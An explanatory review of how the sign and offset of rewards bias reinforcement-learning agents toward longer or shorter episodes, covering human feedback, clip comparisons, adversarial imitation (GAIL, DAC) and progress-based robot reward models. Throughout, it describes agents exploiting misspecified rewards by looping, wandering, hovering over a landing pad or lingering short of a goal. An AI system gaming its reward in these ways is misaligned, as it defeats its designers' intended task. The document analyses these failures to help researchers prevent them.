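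People who receive feedback may also treat it as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if the harmless ones communicated something. A harmless punishment should have no effect on someone who only adds up gains and losses.

### Where the lean towards reward comes from

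If a trainer uses reward to mean "right", she could be giving more reward than punishment partly because the agent is improving. An agent that makes the correct move 80% of the time gives her four chances to reward it for every chance to punish it. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people saw a balanced set of moves, with each possible move shown once, and their average feedback was about zero.

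Improvement can't fully explain why people give more reward than punishment, because Thomaz and Breazeal's subjects already did so early in training, and Knox and Stone's unsuccessful Tetris trainers did so throughout. Some of these people may have rewarded moves that were acceptable but not useful, like the people who praised a dog for walking the wrong way along the path. Others may have pressed the reward key to encourage the agent or to point out what it should do next, as Najar and Chetouani describe. A trainer who does this adds positive reward even when the agent hasn't done anything right.

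Trainers also add to the total when they keep rewarding a skill the agent has already learned. None of these experiments separates the possible reasons, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Researchers could show trainers equal numbers of good and bad moves in a random order and ask them what each key press meant. If trainers still gave more reward than punishment, the agent's improvement couldn't be the reason.

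The bias towards longer episodes also depends on what trainers mean by silence. Suppose one dog owner gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, while another says nothing about correct steps and gives −2 for wrong ones. They agree on which steps are correct, and both reward a correct step 2 points more than a wrong one. But if a lap of the garden contains three correct steps and one wrong one, the first owner's dog earns 2 points per lap and the second owner's dog loses 2. If both dogs maximise their total reward, the first will keep circling and the second has no reason to, although neither owner has expressed a preference about the length of the walk.

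## What comparisons of short clips reveal about duration

When a rater compares two clips of an agent's behaviour, her choice shows which clip is better but not whether either was good, so it doesn't set a zero point on the reward scale. A dog owner who gives treats and scoldings does set one, even if she never thinks about it, because doing nothing counts as 0. A reward learned from comparisons still has a zero point, and its position can decide whether the agent finishes its task or puts off the end for as long as possible.

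### Why a constant cancels

The usual method scores a clip by adding up the learned rewards of its steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Suppose that clips A and B both have k steps and score S(A) and S(B). A per-step offset, which is a constant c added to the reward of every step, raises both scores by kc:

(S(A) + kc) − (S(B) + kc) = S(A) − S(B)

The gap stays the same, so the predicted choice does too. The raters' choices therefore fit the learned reward equally well whatever the value of c. Whole episodes, however, can differ in length. If one lasts T₁ steps and another T₂, the offset changes the gap between their returns by

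c·(T₁ − T₂)

A positive offset therefore favours the longer episode and a negative one the shorter.

Suppose reaching a goal is worth 5. One agent reaches it in 20 steps, while another wanders for 100 steps and never does. Raters see only ten-step clips, one of which ends at the goal.

| Reward for every step | Episode: goal in 20 steps | Episode: 100 steps of wandering | Clip that reaches the goal | Clip of wandering | Predicted choice of the goal clip |
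|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | −20 | 3 | −2 | 99.3% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| +0.2 | 9 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 99.3% |

An agent trained on the reward in the last row would wander instead of going to the goal, although the raters almost always chose the clip that reached the goal. Wandering earns the higher return once the offset exceeds 0.0625 per step, which is the goal's value of 5 divided by the 80 extra steps. More comparisons or more careful raters wouldn't help, since all three rewards predict the same choices. Moderate discounting doesn't help either. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an offset of +0.2 per step, wandering still has a return of 12.7, compared with 7.8 for reaching the goal.

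### What sets the offset instead

If the raters' choices don't determine the offset, something else in the training process does. Christiano and colleagues knew that the offset was arbitrary, and they shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread, which doesn't change which of two episodes has the higher return.

Setting the average reward to zero makes the offset depend on the behaviour in the recordings. Suppose that a robot's 200 recorded steps include eight collisions at −5 each, and every other step has a reward of zero. The average is −0.2, so shifting it to zero adds 0.2 to every step. If the robot's task is to reach the goal in the table, wandering now scores 20 and arriving scores 9.

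Christiano and colleagues' agents couldn't exploit such an offset, because their behaviour no longer determined when an episode ended. If every episode has the same length T, the offset adds the same amount, cT, to each one's total reward. If the agent in the example reaches the goal at step 20 and then waits there until step 100, it outscores the wanderer 25 to 20 with an offset of +0.2, and −15 to −20 with an offset of −0.2.

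Fixing the length also removes a reason to hurry. Without discounting, an agent that arrives at step 90 gets the same total reward of 25 as one that arrives at step 20. An agent will hurry only if later rewards count for less, or if raters prefer clips of an agent waiting at the goal to clips of one still on its way.

Christiano and colleagues fixed episode length only to keep endings from giving hints about the task. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that fixing the length may have become common partly because the usual method does so badly when episodes can vary in length.

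The instructions to raters also affected how endings were rated. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues told raters that a clip showing the agent die was definitely bad, but that they could treat a clip of an agent that was already dead as average play. A rater who follows this advice will choose a clip of an already dead agent more often than a clip of poor play. In a game where a dead agent stayed dead, a reward fitted to these choices could give a bad player an incentive to die, unless the penalty for dying was large enough.

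An agent can also prolong play when an offset isn't the cause. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The agent received no signal when a game ended, so an offset would have added the same amount whatever it did. Christiano and colleagues attribute the behavior to a reward model that had captured only part of what mattered in the game.

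### Clips that end at different times

Knox and colleagues ran into the offset problem in their own experiments, which used a delivery game they built in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Most moves cost 1, and coins, roadblocks and brick roads change that slightly. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns 50, or hits a sheep, which costs 50. They recruited people online, taught them these values as sums of money, let them drive the van, and then asked them to choose between the two clips in each pair, each three moves long.

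In the first round of data, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. From this data, the usual method, which adds up rewards, learned reward functions so poor that a van guided by them always did worse than one driving at random.

Knox and colleagues therefore collected a second round of comparisons with two new kinds of pair. In the first kind, only one clip reached an ending. In the second, both clips reached the same ending but at different times. They made the second kind by taking a clip that ended on its third move, cutting one or two moves from the beginning, and filling the rest of the clip with time after the ending, when the van earns nothing.

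A pair of the second kind can reveal the penalty for a move. A van that arrives on its third move scores −1 − 1 + 50 = 48, and one that arrives on its first scores 50, so the formula predicts that 88% of raters will choose the quicker arrival. If each ordinary move earned 1 instead, the scores would be 52 and 50, and only 12% would choose the quicker arrival. The offset no longer cancels because the two clips contain different numbers of steps that carry a reward.

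With both rounds of data, the usual method learned near-perfect driving whenever it had enough comparisons. This is good evidence that the equal-length pairs lacked something essential, but it doesn't show how much the unequal pairs contributed by themselves, because the researchers added both kinds together.

Raters could also compare whole episodes, as they did in earlier work by Akrour and colleagues, but that takes longer. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as those studies while using less than ten times as much human time. A comparison of short clips therefore took less than a tenth as long as a comparison of whole episodes. They learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame of video. Since a few clips with different endings can reveal the penalty for a step, researchers may not need to show raters many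 full episodes.

### Rewards collected or decisions made

The proof that offsets cancel assumes that raters choose between clips by the total reward within each one. Knox and colleagues call this total the partial return and doubt that people choose that way.

In a simple example, two clips each show a van that starts five cells from its destination and makes two moves, with a reward of −1 per move. The van ends up two cells closer in one clip and two cells further away in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. Most people would surely choose the clip where the van moves closer.

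Knox and colleagues propose that raters instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the highest total reward the agent could still collect from a given position. Suppose the destination has no reward, so V is −5 from five cells away. The van that drives closer ends three cells away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other van ends seven cells away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the difference in regret replaces the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first van.

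The two models can also rank the same clips differently. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip stops before the crash, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the car that is about to crash ranks higher by partial return, but the car that escaped ranks higher by regret.

If raters judge by regret, clips of equal length contain information about duration. In the earlier example, the goal is worth 5, the limit is 100 steps, and the offset is +0.2 per step. An agent that enters the goal at step 20 gives up 80 further steps worth 16, and it could have collected the 5 at the very end anyway. Entering early is therefore a mistake, and the regret model predicts that raters will prefer a clip of an agent that stays outside. With an offset of −0.2, entering is the right decision.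 Because raters would choose differently under the two offsets, their choices can show which offset is wrong. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret are enough to recover the best behaviour.

Regret fits their human data better than partial return, though not by a wide margin. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or chosen to hit a sheep, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The loss, which measures a model's errors, was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. Partial return typically gave the choice people made a 54% chance, and regret gave it 56%. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for an ordinary set of clips.

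A model that could weight the parts of the formula differently reached 0.55. Relative to the rewards within the clip, people gave almost full weight to the value of the clip's final position (0.94), but only about half weight to the value of its starting position (0.53). They seem to have judged clips mainly by what the van had earned and where it had ended up, and to have made less allowance for a bad start.

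Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the racing game Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars. Raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained on the game's own score. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking, so credit for closing in on a car helped the agent.

The regret model is harder to use because computing regret requires an estimate of the best possible behaviour under each reward function the software tries. The model also assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is easy in a small grid but may not be with an unfamiliar robot.

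### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most software still assumes that raters judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens if they judge by regret instead. The advantage of an action is how much the agent gains by taking it instead of the best action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The sum of the advantages in a clip is the negative of its regret. Software that fits a per-step number whose sum explains the raters' choices will therefore find something close to the advantage and treat it as a reward.

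When the exact advantage is used as the reward, the best behaviour is the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. In the example with the two vans, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2, so driving straight there earns 0 from any distance and any detour earns less. Learning is also easier, because the reward for each step shows whether it was the right one.

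A learned advantage contains errors, however, and the usual comparisons can't correct an offset, which shifts every value by the same amount. A van that drives one cell forward and one cell back earns 0 for the first move and −2 for the second, a total of −2 per lap. If the learned values are all too high by more than 1, the total becomes positive, and a van that doesn't discount future reward will drive back and forth forever. Live human reward can also create such loops, but this one arises without any praise from a rater.

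If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. To test whether the sign of the most rewarding loop's total matters, the researchers ran 1,080 simulations in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned value at each step. Adding an offset can't affect the second agent's choices, because all the values rise equally.

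The two agents performed differently in only 75 of the runs, so the mistake was usually harmless in these worlds. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. However, the simulated raters followed the regret model exactly, which real raters don't do.

As a remedy, the paper suggests letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with the reward fixed at 0 from then on, much like Knox and colleagues' clips with different endings. The added steps give the learned values a zero point, and in 30 grid worlds they moved the value of the best action closer to 0, though not all the way. Their effect should also depend on how raters choose. If two vans both drive perfectly and one arrives two moves sooner, a rater who judges by partial return prefers the quicker clip, while one who judges by regret has no preference. That indifference pushes the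 learned value of a good step towards 0, where its advantage should be.

An offset doesn't matter when a chatbot's reward model scores a single finished answer, but it could if developers summed scores over the turns of a conversation. At an average of +0.5 per turn, a ten-turn conversation would total 5 and a three-turn one 1.5, even if the user had wanted a quick answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, training on people's preferences between multi-turn conversations was not yet widespread.

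### Changing how raters choose

When raters don't choose between clips the way software assumes, researchers can change the software or try to change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the latter in three experiments with the delivery game. In one they displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, in another they trained people to calculate it themselves, and in the third they changed only the question raters were asked. Each experiment had a control group that saw the ordinary version.

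The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage judgment by partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The one meant to encourage judgment by regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| What changed | Target | Raters (changed / control) | Did choices fit the target better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes |
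| Figures on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear difference |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly |
| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly |

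Displaying the figures isn't practical, because researchers would need to already know the reward they are trying to learn. Training and rewording are practical, but the groups that received them were small. The statistical tests compared individual choices, so one or two unusual raters could have influenced the results.

Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, possibly because it tired them. People trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. They also had less room to change, since the control group's choices already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return.

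Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider how the clip had turned out, including any luck in the tunnels. The shift in that direction was too small to be significant, but the group's choices moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

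Training raters to match the software's assumption doesn't always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return did use it, but the software that assumed partial return learned worse rewards from their choices than from the control group's. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this happened because the partial-return model can't determine the reward from such choices. The per-step offset is one form of that problem. A rater who notices that the van is heading the wrong way provides some information about whether the episode should end. Training her to count only the coins and costs on the screen may remove that information.

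Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what happened in the clip, which could have had the same effect because it is close to asking about immediate outcomes. The instruction did little harm with fixed-length episodes, but it would be riskier where the agent can choose when to stop.

None of the questions in these experiments mentioned time. A researcher who wants raters to care about speed could tell them how long the whole episode took, or ask which van was more likely to arrive soon.

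### How capable the rater thinks the agent is

Raters may also choose a slower route because they don't trust the agent to manage the faster one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination quickly along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one.

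Suppose that the cliff road takes 10 steps and the detour 25, and that the penalty is 1 for each step and 50 for going over the edge. If the car has a 1% chance of going over at each step on the cliff road, it has about a 10% chance of falling before the end. The average total penalty is then about 15, which is less than the 25 for the detour. With a 5% chance per step, the risk of falling rises to about 40% and the average penalty to about 30, so the detour is better. (These figures ignore the few steps that a car avoids by falling early.) Two raters who want the same thing can therefore prefer different routes because they disagree about how likely the driver is to go over the edge.

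The regret model can't represent this disagreement, because it assumes the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect agent in the formula with the agent the rater imagines. In their human study, beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected people's choices, and simple interventions could change those beliefs.

In this model too, the two clips in a pair have the same length. A rater might see ten steps along the cliff and the first ten steps of the detour, and choose the detour because it looks safer. The agent trained on her choice will have longer episodes, but her choice doesn't show that she prefers longer episodes for their own sake. The extra time is worth it if the agent is clumsy, but if it is more skilful than she thinks, the learned reward will favour a longer route than the task warrants, a duration bias caused by her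 mistaken belief.

Too much confidence in the agent leads to the opposite mistake. A rater who imagines a perfect driver may choose the route along the cliff for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should ideally imagine the best agent that training on their choices could produce. In simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse results, and results were usually best when raters' beliefs were closer to the recommended one.

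They also prove a limit on the damage for a simple case, in which raters compare single steps without error and the trained agent follows every preference. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one place by δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

If δ is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss is at most 5. If the discount factor is 0.99, the loss could be as much as 50, because the agent may make the same bad choice repeatedly.

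Raters who follow an agent through its training may underestimate it, because they see it at its worst first. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their comparisons while the agent still acted at random, then asked for fewer and fewer as training went on. A rater who has just watched a robot flail might reasonably favour cautious movements, and her choices would stay in the data after the robot had learned to walk. In the Atari experiments, the software trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so the earliest judgments eventually dropped out. Researchers could test whether earlier viewing affects judgments by having one group of raters watch a clumsy agent and another group watch a skilled one, then showing both groups the same pairs of clips.

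## How learning from demonstrations rewards survival and progress

A recorded demonstration contains no rewards and no choices between clips, so researchers have to compute the reward with a formula. The formula determines which rewards are positive or negative, because the recording doesn't. One common formula never gives a negative reward, so extra steps never lower the total. Agents trained with it have kept going until the time limit in tasks that the demonstrator finished in about ten steps.

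### Rewarding an agent for passing as the demonstrator

Adversarial imitation trains an agent against a second program, the discriminator. The discriminator receives single steps from the demonstrations and from the agent's attempts, and estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward rises with D, and the discriminator keeps learning as the agent improves. If the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the discriminator's best estimate is D = 0.5. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016.

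Researchers have mostly used three formulas to turn D into a reward. The table uses natural logarithms.

| D | Positive form: −log(1 − D) | Negative form: log D | Two-signed form: log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The two-signed form is the sum of the other two. All three rise with D, so each gives higher rewards to steps that look more like the demonstrator's. They differ in whether taking a step is better than ending the episode, after which the agent normally earns 0.

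### Why an agent may avoid the goal

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a task that has two places, A and B, and a goal. The demonstrator always goes from A to B and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The step from A to B makes up half of both the demonstrator's and the agent's steps, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets D = 2/3. The step from B back to A gets D = 0 because the demonstrator never takes it.

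The positive form gives these steps rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's direct route returns 1.78, the route with the detour returns 2.44, and going back and forth forever returns about 35. The direct route would have the highest return only if the step to the goal earned about 50 times as much as the step from A to B, or if the discount factor were below about 0.73.

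The discriminator's continued learning doesn't necessarily solve this. If the agent never finishes, only the demonstrator steps to the goal, so the reward for that step rises. But Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) point out in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that researchers cap the reward in practice to keep training stable. With a cap of 13.8, which corresponds to a D of 0.999999, one more lap still gains the agent 0.69 and loses it only 0.27 by delaying the final reward. The reward for the step from A to B doesn't fall, because that step still makes up half of both the agent's and the demonstrator's steps.

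The negative form has the opposite fault. Suppose a demonstrator keeps a simulated walker upright for 1,000 steps. An agent that imitates this perfectly has D = 0.5 throughout and loses 0.69 per step, for a discounted return of about −69. An agent that falls on its first step, with D = 0.01, gets a total of −4.6, so falling immediately earns a higher return than perfect imitation.

Under the two-signed form, a perfect imitator receives 0 per step, so continuing the episode does not change its total reward. But an untrained agent is easy to distinguish from the demonstrator, so D is usually below 0.5 and the reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly end their episodes early instead of learning to imitate.

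### Learning a reward for the ending

Kostrikov and colleagues trace these problems to the reward of 0 that the agent receives after an episode ends. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, after every episode in both the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. An extra number in each state's description indicates whether it is the absorbing state. The discriminator then estimates D for the absorbing state as it does for any other.

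If D is 0.5 there, an agent that finishes the task with A and B earns 0.69 per step forever afterwards, about 69 in total. An agent that circles earns 0.69 only on every other step, so finishing is now better. Knox and Stone's continuing maze also let rewards continue after the goal, but it did so by sending the robot back to the start.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a particular block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded the demonstrations. Given 600 demonstrations, an agent trained on the positive form without the absorbing state failed completely, while DAC learned quickly. DAC's published algorithm also uses the two-signed form, so the absorbing state may not explain the whole difference.

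DAC gives every ending the same absorbing state, which could cause problems when an episode can end in success or failure. Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. A trained program supplied 1,000 recorded demonstrations of about ten steps each. In one world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The table shows how often the agents completed each task.

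| Method | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive form | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative form | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Two-signed form | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The positive form produced agents whose episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. With DAC, the agent found the red door about as often as it would have by choosing at random. Most of the return can come from the absorbing state, which is the same behind every door, so choosing the right door makes little difference to the total.

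Jena and colleagues call the form that can take either sign "neutral", and it did best in this comparison. But its lead over the negative form is fairly small, and each result comes from only three trained agents. The researchers also wrote their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, so the results may not apply to the original.

The argument for the neutral form assumes a perfect judge that gives +1 for a demonstrated action and −1 for any other. Under that judge, an agent that alternates between wrong and right actions to avoid finishing always earns less than one that finishes. The argument doesn't cover loops with more right actions than wrong ones, such as the dog's lap of the garden. A discriminator that keeps learning offers some protection against these loops, because D falls for steps that the agent takes more often than the demonstrator.

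### The sign matters only when the agent can end the episode

The neutral form did much worse in tasks where the agent has to stay upright. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Yawei Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated bodies. The table shows four of them, with a score of about 1 meaning the agent matched the demonstrator.

| Formula | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | Half-cheetah | Reacher |
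|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive form | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Negative form | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Two-signed form | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Exponential form, e^D | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Episodes have a fixed length in two of the six tasks, the half-cheetah and Reacher (a simulated arm). All eight formulas worked about equally well on those two, including formulas that give only rewards or only penalties. In the other four tasks, the agent can end an episode early, and the choice of formula determined whether it learned at all. A per-step offset would produce this pattern.

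Making the reward positive wasn't always enough for the agent to learn well. The exponential form gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, however little the step resembles the demonstrator's. Wang suspects this large guaranteed reward harms learning early in training, when few of the agent's steps could pass for the demonstrator's.

### Hovering above the landing pad

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained agents on ten human demonstrations of Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They tried GAIL with the positive form and with a simpler reward between 0 and 1. In the ordinary game, both versions scored at least 250, close to the human's 254. When they changed the game so that only a successful landing ended an episode, the scores fell to −7 and 4. Adding absorbing states raised them to 110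 and 186.

The fall in scores fits survival bias, since landing was now the only way to stop collecting rewards. But the same rewards worked well in the ordinary game, where landing also ends an episode. Hovering may be less attractive there because the craft can crash, which would also end its rewards.

In a third version of the game, every episode ran to the time limit. GAIL learned to land from some starting positions, but from others the craft hovered at the goal. Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent had little reason to stay on the ground, because the learned reward for switching the engines off there was only slightly higher than the reward for other actions. They call this survival bias too, but that explanation fits less well because the agent had no early ending to avoid.

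Their method multiplies the discriminator's reward by a score for how closely each step resembles the demonstrations. This greatly increased the reward for switching off after landing, and the best version scored 257 in the game without endings. During training, though, its agents still alternated between landing and partly hovering. The researchers think this is because the method's reward, too, is never negative.

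These experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers have since found other uses for discriminators. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes Adversarial Motion Priors, a method that combines a discriminator's reward for moving in a natural style with a separate reward for following commands. Researchers have used it to train four-legged and humanoid robots. Newer methods generate movements directly with diffusion models. HuMBLE itself rewards a robot for matching recorded human movements, and avoids discriminators because they can make training unstable.

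### Using the clock as a measure of progress

Another approach is to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 methods for scoring robots with large pretrained models, many of which learn to estimate progress. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a frame's position in a successful demonstration. If a video lasts T seconds, the frame at t seconds gets the label

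progress = t / T

If progress is labeled by elapsed time, a frame four seconds into a ten-second video counts as 40% complete. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes World Value Models, which learns from labels of this kind, and Rank2Reward, which uses only the order of the frames and learns to score later ones higher.

The fraction of a demonstration's time that has elapsed is a reasonable substitute for progress if the demonstration succeeds, every part of it brings the task closer to completion, and the demonstrators divide their time between the parts in similar ways. This holds even if they work at different overall speeds. If one person takes five seconds and another takes 20, but both work at a steady pace, each is halfway through the task when half their time has passed. Speed does matter for a method such as RynnValue, which predicts the seconds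 left until completion, because halfway through the task the faster person has 2.5 seconds left and the slower person has ten.

When a demonstrator pauses, elapsed time no longer matches progress. Suppose one demonstrator picks up a cup after four seconds and puts it on a shelf after ten. Another does the same but holds the cup still for ten seconds after picking it up. In the second video, which lasts 20 seconds, the progress label rises from 20% to 70% during the pause, even though the scene stays the same.

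Retries cause a worse error. A third demonstrator picks up the cup at four seconds, drops it at five, picks it up again at ten and finishes at 15. The label rises from 33% to 67% while the cup lies on the table. The demonstrator is back where she was before the first grasp, but a model trained on this video could learn to score a dropped cup higher than one that hasn't been picked up yet.

A model given only the current frame has no information about how long a pause has lasted, so it learns an average of the labels. A model that is also given the preceding video can learn to track elapsed time, but it may need that video to judge progress at all. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) argues that progress depends on what has already happened and isn't directly visible in a single frame. For example, a closed drawer can look the same before and after someone puts a cup inside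 it.

### Teaching models that progress can stop or fall

Several methods alter the videos or the labels to make elapsed time less useful for predicting progress. ReWiND (2025) plays parts of demonstrations backwards so that the model learns to lower its score, and marks the position of only the first frame so that the model can't use frame positions to tell the time. World Value Models repeats or reverses frames to imitate pauses and setbacks. Robometer adds comparisons between whole episodes, including failed ones. Event2Reward (2026) combines time labels with comparisons of which moment in an episode is further along, so its score can stay level during a pause or fall when progress is lost.

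Reversed videos teach a model only part of what it needs to know, because real setbacks look different. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas a reversed video of someone picking up a cup shows a hand carefully putting it back.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of robots attempting real tasks. Human annotators had marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. The models' accuracy figures imply that progress rose in about 90% of the scored changes, so a program that always answered "rising" would be right about that often. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models on this test, was right 87% of the time. It recognised 92% of the rises but only 36% of the falls.

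One version of RynnValue recognised 51% of the falls, but only about 15% of the falls it predicted were real. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked the whole shelf over. Five of nine models lowered their scores, but two finished with higher scores than they had given before the accident. When elapsed time and the state of the task implied different scores, most of the models scored according to elapsed time.

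A common test of these models would miss this fault. It checks whether later frames of successful demonstrations get higher scores, so a score that simply rose with elapsed time would pass perfectly. The models are more useful for judging finished attempts. When several attempts at the same task differed in how much of it they completed, the best models gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

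### Whether lingering pays

Rewarding an agent at every step with its current level of progress can make it linger, even if the measure of progress is perfect. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each adding 10%, and the time limit is 100 steps. One agent finishes as quickly as it can, and another stops at 90% and waits until time runs out. The table shows their undiscounted returns.

| Reward | Finishes at step 10 | Waits at 90% |
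|---|---|---|
| Level of progress, success ends the episode | 5.5 | 86.4 |
| Level of progress, every episode lasts 100 steps | 95.5 | 86.4 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If success ends the episode, waiting at 90% progress earns far more than finishing, because each step spent there is worth nearly as much as the single final step. Discounting hardly helps, since waiting still earns more whenever the discount factor is above 0.1. If the episode continues after success, the agent earns 1 per step once the task is finished, so finishing early earns more. A reward for the level of progress can therefore encourage either speed or delay, depending on whether success ends the episode.

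Rewarding the change in progress removes the benefit of waiting. The changes add up to the final level of progress minus the starting level, so a pause adds no reward and undoing a step takes away the reward the step gave. The agent has a reason to hurry only if later rewards are discounted.

Event2Reward uses a related method called potential-based shaping, which adds the following to the reward of each step:

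γ·p(next) − p(now)

Here p is the estimated progress. With γ at 0.99, an agent that waits at 90% loses 0.009 per step.

These sums cancel only if the same situation always gets the same score. If a model has learned to count time, the score of an agent that holds a cup still might rise from 20% to 70%, earning the agent 0.5 for doing nothing. A model that compares pairs of frames can cause a larger problem. Suppose it gives +0.3 each time a robot picks up a cup and −0.3 for each drop it detects, but it detects only half of the drops. Picking up the cup and dropping it again then earns 0.15 on average, and the robot can repeat this indefinitely. Trainers can create positive circuits like this one, but here the cause is the model's failure to detect setbacks.

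These conclusions follow from the arithmetic, but experiments have not yet confirmed them. Liang and colleagues tested how well models score existing videos, but not whether robots trained on those scores learn to linger.

### When engineers reward survival on purpose

Engineers often want an agent to keep going. Zhang and colleagues trained three humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed and direction, and gave them 30 points for every step before the episode ended. Following the commanded speed earned up to 5 more points per step, and so did turning at the commanded rate. A robot that stayed upright but ignored its commands could therefore collect about three-quarters of the available reward, before any penalties.

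The researchers say they added this bonus to encourage longer episodes and keep the total reward positive. They also penalise jerky movements, sliding feet and strong forces in the joints. An untrained robot might lose 8 points per step to these penalties and earn only 1 for following commands, so without the bonus it would score higher by falling over at once. With the bonus, it earns a net 23 points for each further step.

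The bonus doesn't make an upright robot ignore its commands, because the robot gets the same 30 points per step whether or not it obeys them. The bonus is also safe because the task of following commands is never completed. Episodes end at the time limit or when something goes wrong, such as a fall or the robot's feet colliding. If Zhang and colleagues had instead trained the robot to walk to a door and stop, the same bonus would have strongly rewarded it for not reaching the door.

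### What is left without a demonstrator

To see how much the demonstrator contributes to survival bias, Kostrikov and colleagues trained the hopper without demonstrations, fixing D at 0.5 for every step. The agent then earned 0.69 per step whatever it did. It still scored about 1,000 on the hopper's true reward, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that had copied demonstrations directly. The true reward includes 1 point per step for staying upright, so standing still for a full episode would also score about 1,000.

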